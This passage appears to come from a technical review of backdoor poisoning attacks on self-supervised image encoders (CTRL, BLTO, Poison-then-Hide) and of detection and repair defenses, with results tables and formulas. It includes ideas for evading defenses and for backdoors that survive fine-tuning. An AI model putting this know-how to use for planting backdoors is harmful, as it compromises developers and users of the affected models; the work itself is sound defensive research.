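| Detector | CTRL: true positives | CTRL: false positives | BLTO: true positives | BLTO: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
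| DeDe | 96.2% | 94% | 51.4% | 47% |
| DECREE | 56.9% | 37% | 70.4% | 35% |
| DEFUSE | 75.5% | 23% | 86.8% | 20% |

DeDe flagged nearly everything in the CTRL test and did little better than chance on BLTO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to image size, since they used 224 × 224 pixel images and DeDe's designers used 64 × 64. DEFUSE clearly did best, with an AUPRC of 0.84 for CTRL and 0.88 for BLTO, but its false positive rate of 20% is very high for practical use. If 100 of 100,000 submitted images had BLTO's trigger, DEFUSE would catch about 87 of them and raise nearly 20,000 false alarms.

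In this test, Chen and colleagues planted CTRL in a CLIP encoder, where its ASR was 63.6%, so the result doesn't cover the SSL methods that CTRL's designers attacked. They planted BLTO in a SimSiam encoder with 650 poisons and measured an ASR of 87.2%. Several of the same researchers had measured only 31.6% for BLTO in their Noisy Alignment paper, with the same SSL method and about the same number of poisons. They don't explain the difference.

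They did test an attacker who knows about DEFUSE and adds a second perturbation of up to 16/255 to a triggered picture so that the drawing resembles it more closely. The AUROC fell to 0.78, and adding noise to the pictures before checking them raised it to 0.90. They illustrate the attack with 50 randomly chosen pictures and don't report results separately for CTRL or BLTO. An attacker might evade DEFUSE more easily by choosing a target class that looks like the triggered picture. If the encoder mistakes a triggered Doberman for a Rottweiler, the drawing should show a similar dog, which leaves DEFUSE little to detect.

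### Comparing encoders with one another

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) makes the comparison without generating an image. It relies on the hypothesis that large encoders trained separately learn to represent images in compatible ways. If trusted encoders represent an image as a cat and the suspect encoder represents it as a Rottweiler, the disagreement is evidence of tampering.

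Embeddings from different encoders have different lengths and coordinates, so a small network first learns to compare them. It processes the suspect embedding together with those of $K$ reference encoders and computes

$$-E = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(h_s,\, h_k\big) + \beta,$$

where $h_s$ and $h_k$ are the processed embeddings and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. The energy $E$ is low when the embeddings agree. In training, the network sees matched embeddings of one picture and mismatched embeddings of different pictures, and learns to tell them apart. It needs no poisons.

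Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average difference in energy between mismatched and matched embeddings is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder and the references. The more the encoders have in common, the easier it is to spot a mismatch. But the proof applies to mismatches drawn at random. An attacker can choose which picture to disguise and which class to target, so a Doberman picture with the trigger and a Rottweiler's embedding could be a much closer match than a random pair.

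A second version of the network repairs embeddings instead of flagging them. It learns to remove noise from clean embeddings using the references, then does the same to suspect ones. Chen and colleagues tested it on seven attacks, with DINOv2 and SigLIP2 as references. On average, repair lowered the ASR from 99.18% to 3.43%, raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.60% to 66.49%, and left clean accuracy at 77.47%. In the same test, DeDe lowered the average ASR to about 34% but left clean accuracy at only about 30%.

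If the paper lists its results in the same order as the attacks, the detector's AUROC was 0.99 for CTRL and 0.84 for BLTO, and repair lowered their ASRs to 1.98% and 3.31%. BLTO may be harder to detect because its trigger contains features of the target class, which could move the reference embeddings in the same direction. But the AUROC was also 0.84 for BadEncoder's visible patch, so the target-class features may not be the reason.

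These tests used a DINO encoder, which the attacks' designers had not tried. Without a defense, CTRL's ASR was almost 100% and BLTO's was about 94%. The attacker in this paper controls pretraining and supplies the encoder, so the results don't show that a few poisons in someone else's dataset would work as well on DINO.

Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the defense and can corrupt its references. With four references, corrupting one left the ASR at 0% in three of the four cases, but corrupting SigLIP2 raised it to 25.7%. Corrupting two gave ASRs from 0% to 78.2%, and corrupting all four gave 100%. They didn't test an attacker who leaves the references alone and optimizes a trigger to fool both them and the suspect encoder. BLTO could be adapted to do this by adding the references to its objective. Such an attack seems worth testing because the repair network was weaker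 against ordinary adversarial perturbations, where the average ASR was still 36.3%.

DEFUSE and Platonic Defense both depend on a trusted encoder, but DINOv2 and similar models learned from very large web collections, which data poisoners would target. Using several references from different developers reduces the risk that one attacker has poisoned them all. A developer who trusts DINOv2 completely could build the classifier on it and discard the suspect encoder. The defenses are most useful to someone who needs that particular encoder, for example because it was trained on specialized images, but the references must also represent those images well.

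### From triggered inputs back to poisons

If DEFUSE caught BLTO's poisons as often as it caught triggered test pictures, it would remove about 434 of 500 from a CIFAR-10-sized dataset, along with some 9,800 clean pictures. The remaining 66 poisons would make up 0.17% of the data. That might still be enough for the attack to work, since CTRL had an attack success rate of roughly 24% when Li and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-10.

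There is little reason to expect such a high catch rate. A poisoned truck has the embedding of a truck, so the diffusion model should draw a truck and the reference encoders should agree, without the mismatch that exposes a triggered cat. DEFUSE's results on the visible patch are consistent with this. It caught 85.2% of the pictures with the trigger in a balanced test set, but only 43.8% in the training set with 1% poisons, and the ASR fell only from 51.2% to 49.1%. The limit on how many pictures it could remove may also have lowered the catch rate.

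DEFUSE, like PatchSearch, improved greatly when a classifier trained with 10,000 clean pictures was added. It then caught 99.8% of the poisons, and the ASR fell to 0.1%. Chen and colleagues left CTRL and BLTO out of this test, so the results don't show whether the classifier can learn to recognize a faint trigger from the few poisons that DEFUSE finds first.

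## Whether the backdoor survives later training

Poisoned images that get past a filter can leave a backdoor in the encoder, but the attack succeeds only if the finished classifier has the backdoor too. That depends partly on how the developer uses the encoder. The simplest method is to freeze the encoder and label each new image by a vote among the nearest labeled embeddings. The developer can also train a classifier on the frozen encoder's embeddings, or fine-tune the whole network by training the encoder and classifier together on labeled images. A developer who suspects a backdoor may try to repair the encoder first.

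### What a frozen encoder passes on

A classifier on a frozen encoder receives only an image's embedding. So if a cat image with the trigger has exactly the same embedding as a clean Rottweiler image, any such classifier will give both the same label.

Real embeddings overlap only approximately, but a linear probe tolerates small differences. Suppose it gives class $k$ the score $w_k^{\mathsf T}h + b_k$ for an embedding $h$, and a clean Rottweiler's score for "Rottweiler" exceeds its score for "cat" by a margin $m$. A triggered cat whose embedding lies at a distance $d$ from that Rottweiler's must also score higher for "Rottweiler" than for "cat" if

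$$m > \|w_{\text{Rottweiler}} - w_{\text{cat}}\|\, d.$$

With a margin of 2 and a weight difference of length 4, this covers every triggered cat within a distance of 0.5.

If the embeddings of triggered cats are farther from those of Rottweilers, a classifier could in principle separate the two. But the developer's labeled pictures don't contain the trigger, so training never penalizes a boundary that classifies triggered cats as Rottweilers. A developer who knew the trigger could add it to some labeled cats and train the classifier to tell the two apart, as long as their embeddings didn't coincide.

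All of BLTO's main scores come from nearest-neighbor votes. In some repair tests, Sun and colleagues used a small three-layer network as the classifier instead. The attack success rate before repair was 90.33%, close to the 91.27% measured with a nearest-neighbor vote and SimCLR, so BLTO's backdoor probably works about as well with a trained classifier. They don't report testing BLTO with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

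### More labels help the attacker

When Li and colleagues trained the classifier on more labeled pictures per class, its clean accuracy and CTRL's ASR both rose, and the results varied less between runs. With 50 per class, the ASR on CIFAR-10 with SimSiam was around 75%.

Entanglement would explain the rise, since more labels help the classifier locate the target class, and the triggered images lie with that class. With only a few labels, the classifier's boundary depends heavily on which images the developer chose, which would explain the larger variation between runs.

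This reasoning assumes a frozen encoder. With full fine-tuning, a larger labeled set can also change the encoder more, which could weaken the backdoor. Li and colleagues didn't vary the number of labels and the fine-tuning method together, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

### What full fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning moves the embeddings themselves, so an overlap that existed after pretraining may disappear. But the labeled pictures are still clean, and triggered pictures move only as a side effect. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on $n$ labeled pictures, the embedding of a triggered picture $x_*$ changes by approximately

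$$\Delta f(x_*) \approx -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_*)\,J(x_i)^{\mathsf T} g_i.$$

The matrix $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of a picture's embedding with respect to the encoder's weights, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of labeled picture $x_i$. The product $J(x_*)J(x_i)^{\mathsf T}$ is large when the two pictures' embeddings depend on the same weights in similar ways. Training therefore tends to move a triggered cat's embedding along with those of the clean pictures whose embeddings depend on mostly the same weights. This may restore the correct label if those pictures are cats, but the triggered cat tends to stay mislabeled if they are Rottweilers.

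Some of the trigger's effect may pass through channels that output zero on every clean image. With ReLU, the usual activation function, the labeled images produce no gradient for those channels, so fine-tuning changes them only through weight decay, if any. Fine-Pruning, a repair method from supervised learning, removes channels that stay inactive on clean images, so it targets the part of a backdoor that fine-tuning can't easily change.

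### CTRL after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues compared the two ways of training a classifier on CIFAR-10, using encoders pretrained with SimCLR on CTRL's poisons.

| Trigger magnitude | What the developer trains | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Classifier only | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| 50 | Whole network | 84.4% | 65.1% |
| 100 | Classifier only | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| 100 | Whole network | 84.5% | 71.7% |

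The paper calls the effect of fine-tuning "modest" and cites the 2.2-point drop in ASR at magnitude 50. At magnitude 100, the default strength for test images, the ASR falls by 14.6 points, from 86.3% to 71.7%. Fine-tuning also reduces the gain from a stronger trigger. Raising the magnitude from 50 to 100 increases the ASR by 19 points when the encoder stays frozen but by only 6.6 points after fine-tuning.

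The backdoor clearly survived this test, but the fine-tuning may have been very short. Li and colleagues normally used 50 labeled pictures per class (500 in total for CIFAR-10) and trained the classifier for 20 passes with a batch size of 512. All 500 pictures fit into one batch, so each pass made one update. They list no separate schedule for fine-tuning the whole network. If they used the same one, the encoder's weights changed only 20 times. A developer with 50,000 labeled pictures would make about 1,960 updates on that schedule.

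The test set also included the 500 labeled pictures. Memorizing them would raise a fine-tuned network's clean accuracy by up to about one point, which could account for a quarter of the apparent improvement. The overlap should affect the ASR less, because the network never trained on those pictures with the trigger.

The table has one result for each combination, and Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs for it, so the difference between drops of 2.2 and 14.6 points could be partly noise. Still, a 14.6-point drop after perhaps 20 updates is a reason to test longer fine-tuning before assuming that CTRL survives it.

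### Attacks designed to survive fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can remove a backdoor almost completely. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Latent, in which the attacker tampers with the encoder and relies on some of its layers staying frozen. Latent's attack success rate (ASR) falls from 99% to 0% when the developer trains every layer. In the paper's own tests, fine-tuning a CLIP encoder on satellite images reduced the ASR of FAB, another tampering attack, by 97.9 percentage points.

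They then designed an attack that becomes active only after fine-tuning. The attacker makes $K$ fine-tuned copies of the encoder, with weights $\theta'_1, \dots, \theta'_K$, to imitate what a developer might do, and looks for a faint pattern $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{base}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(f_\theta,\delta) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{ft}}}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\theta'_k}(x+\alpha\delta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\big], \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

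The first term keeps the original model from assigning triggered pictures to the target class $y^{\text{adv}}$, and the second makes the fine-tuned copies assign them to that class. The factor $\alpha$ sets the trigger's strength, and the two $\lambda$ values weight the terms. The attacker next trains the encoder on the trigger and the developer's expected task together, then suppresses the trigger's visible effect before releasing the encoder.

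Learning the expected task during this step was critical. This may be because fine-tuning changes the encoder less if it already does the task well. CLIP was harder to attack than a ResNet-50, and Jin and colleagues suggest a related reason, that CLIP's embeddings move more during clean fine-tuning.

In one test, the attacker prepared with one satellite dataset, and the developer fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on another. The ASR was 94.1%. Jin and colleagues also report a stricter flip rate of 87.5%, which counts only pictures from other classes that change to the target label when the attacker adds the trigger. The difference between the two rates matters even more with few classes. On tissue slides labeled "tumor" or "no tumor", Latent had an ASR of 57.0% but a flip rate of 1.9%, so its trigger had almost no effect.

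Jin and colleagues' attacker changes the encoder's weights and has labeled examples of the developer's task, so these results don't show that a backdoor planted through poisoned images alone could survive full fine-tuning. But a data poisoner could adapt one of their ideas by fine-tuning copies of BLTO's surrogate and optimizing the trigger against those copies as well.

Developers may also use parameter-efficient tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. Low-rank adaptation, for example, replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. For a 512 × 512 layer and a rank of 8, the developer trains 8,192 numbers and leaves the 262,144 in $W$ unchanged. The original response to the trigger remains in $W$, so training would have to cancel it rather than overwrite it. A backdoor might therefore survive better than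 under full fine-tuning, but none of the studies discussed here tests CTRL or BLTO with parameter-efficient tuning or long full fine-tuning.

One of Dai and colleagues' SimCLR encoders would be a good starting point because CTRL reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.9% on it. A researcher could fine-tune it on all of CIFAR-10's labeled images with each method and measure the ASR after every epoch.

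### Repairing BLTO's encoder

Sun and colleagues tried three repair methods on a CIFAR-10 encoder that had trained on BLTO's poisons.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.97% | 90.33% |
| Pruning (CLP) | 85.12% | 87.57% |
| Distillation | 89.52% | 81.08% |
| Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 80.26% | 56.87% |

CLP removes channels that could react too strongly to small changes. For each channel it computes an upper limit $\sigma$ on how much the output can change relative to the input, and it prunes the channel if

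$$\sigma > \mu + u\,s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these limits within the layer. The results in the table are for $u = 4$. Lower values prune more channels, but at most settings that kept clean accuracy above 80%, BLTO's ASR remained high. CLP assumes that a few unusually sensitive channels carry the backdoor. BLTO may instead work through channels that the encoder needs to recognize ordinary trucks, in which case pruning would damage both.

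Distillation trains a second encoder, the student, to reproduce what the suspect encoder does on clean pictures. The student doesn't train on triggered pictures, so it may learn the useful behavior without the backdoor. Saha and colleagues used this method successfully against their visible patch, but it lowered BLTO's ASR by only about 9 points.

I-BAU looks for the one perturbation that causes the most errors across many clean pictures and trains the model to classify the altered pictures correctly:

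$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the encoder together with its classifier, $y_i$ is the correct label and $C$ limits the size of the perturbation. I-BAU also estimates how the worst perturbation changes as the weights change, and BLTO's outer step leaves out this kind of indirect effect. After 50 passes, I-BAU had lowered the ASR by about 33 points and clean accuracy by almost 11. This left an ASR of 56.87%, still higher than the 32.18% for CTRL with no repair in Sun and colleagues' SimCLR test.

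Distillation and I-BAU both had access to the whole clean CIFAR-10 training set. This favors the defender, because a developer with that much clean data could discard the suspect encoder and train a new one.

These results are hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues don't make clear how well the same trigger works on a clean encoder. If its ASR there is the 80% to 90% that Chen, Gui and colleagues measured, even a perfect repair would leave the ASR in that range, as CLP and distillation did. Distillation might then have removed nearly all the effect the poisons had added. If the trigger has little effect on a clean encoder, CLP and distillation largely failed.

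I-BAU makes a model less sensitive to small perturbations in general, so it should weaken BLTO whether the trigger works through a learned backdoor or as an ordinary adversarial perturbation. We therefore can't tell from I-BAU's greater success which of the two explanations is right.

### Repair methods tested on other triggers

*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) studied distillation in more detail. Distillation reduced the attack success rate from 80.87% to 27.51%, with a 6.35% drop in accuracy. The paper tested only two attacks, BadEncoder and the one by Saha and colleagues, and both use visible patches.

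The best version of the distillation defense first fine-tunes the teacher on clean data to weaken the backdoor before distillation. It also trains the student briefly on clean data instead of starting from random weights or the poisoned encoder. An attention-based loss then compares the features that the two networks emphasize. This could help against a small patch, which concentrates the poisoned encoder's response in one place, but it may not help against CTRL and BLTO, which spread their changes over the whole image.

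*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) introduced MIMIC, which uses mutual information to choose which of the teacher's layers the student learns from. It needs less than 5% of the clean data and significantly lowered the ASR of two SSL attacks. Jin and colleagues later tested seven defenses, including MIMIC, against their own attack. MIMIC and five others either couldn't reliably remove the backdoor without substantially reducing accuracy or failed after further clean fine-tuning. The exception works only on CLIP models. A low ASR immediately after repair is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, at least when the attacker designed it to return.

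Some newer tests do include hidden triggers. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) poisoned 3% of the data used to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder, with triggers that included faint noise over the whole picture and WaNet's slight warping. Its repair fine-tunes a copy of the model on 2,000 examples of what it should forget, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{forget}} - \theta)$$

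The number $\lambda$ controls how much to subtract. The subtraction lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 98% in every case. But the encoder learned from images paired with text, and a developer facing CTRL or BLTO would first need suitable examples for the encoder to unlearn.

Two papers from 2025 test defenses against CTRL. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* describes repairing SimCLR encoders poisoned at a rate of 0.5%, half of CTRL's usual rate. *Secure Transfer Learning* addresses how to train a clean classifier even when both the encoder and the developer's labeled data may be poisoned. In such tests, the ASR before repair matters as much as the ASR afterward. Li and colleagues achieved an ASR of only about 50% with CTRL on CIFAR-10 at a 0.5% poisoning rate.

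Repair can also suppress one trigger while leaving the model open to others. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested this on supervised CIFAR classifiers by generating alternative triggers and fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that contained them. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 95% for three of the attacks, including WaNet. For a fourth, whose trigger varies with the image, it fell to near chance on CIFAR-10 but remained high on CIFAR-100. BLTO's trigger also varies with the image, so a repair test should include triggers from both the original generator and a newly trained one.

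The Platonic Defense by Chen and colleagues leaves the encoder unchanged and cleans its embeddings before they reach the classifier. The backdoor stays in the encoder, so the developer has to clean the embedding of every picture. In one test of how much computation this takes, the most accurate setting ran the cleaning network 36 times per picture. Fine-tuning the encoder later would change its embeddings, so the developer would probably have to retrain the cleaning network.
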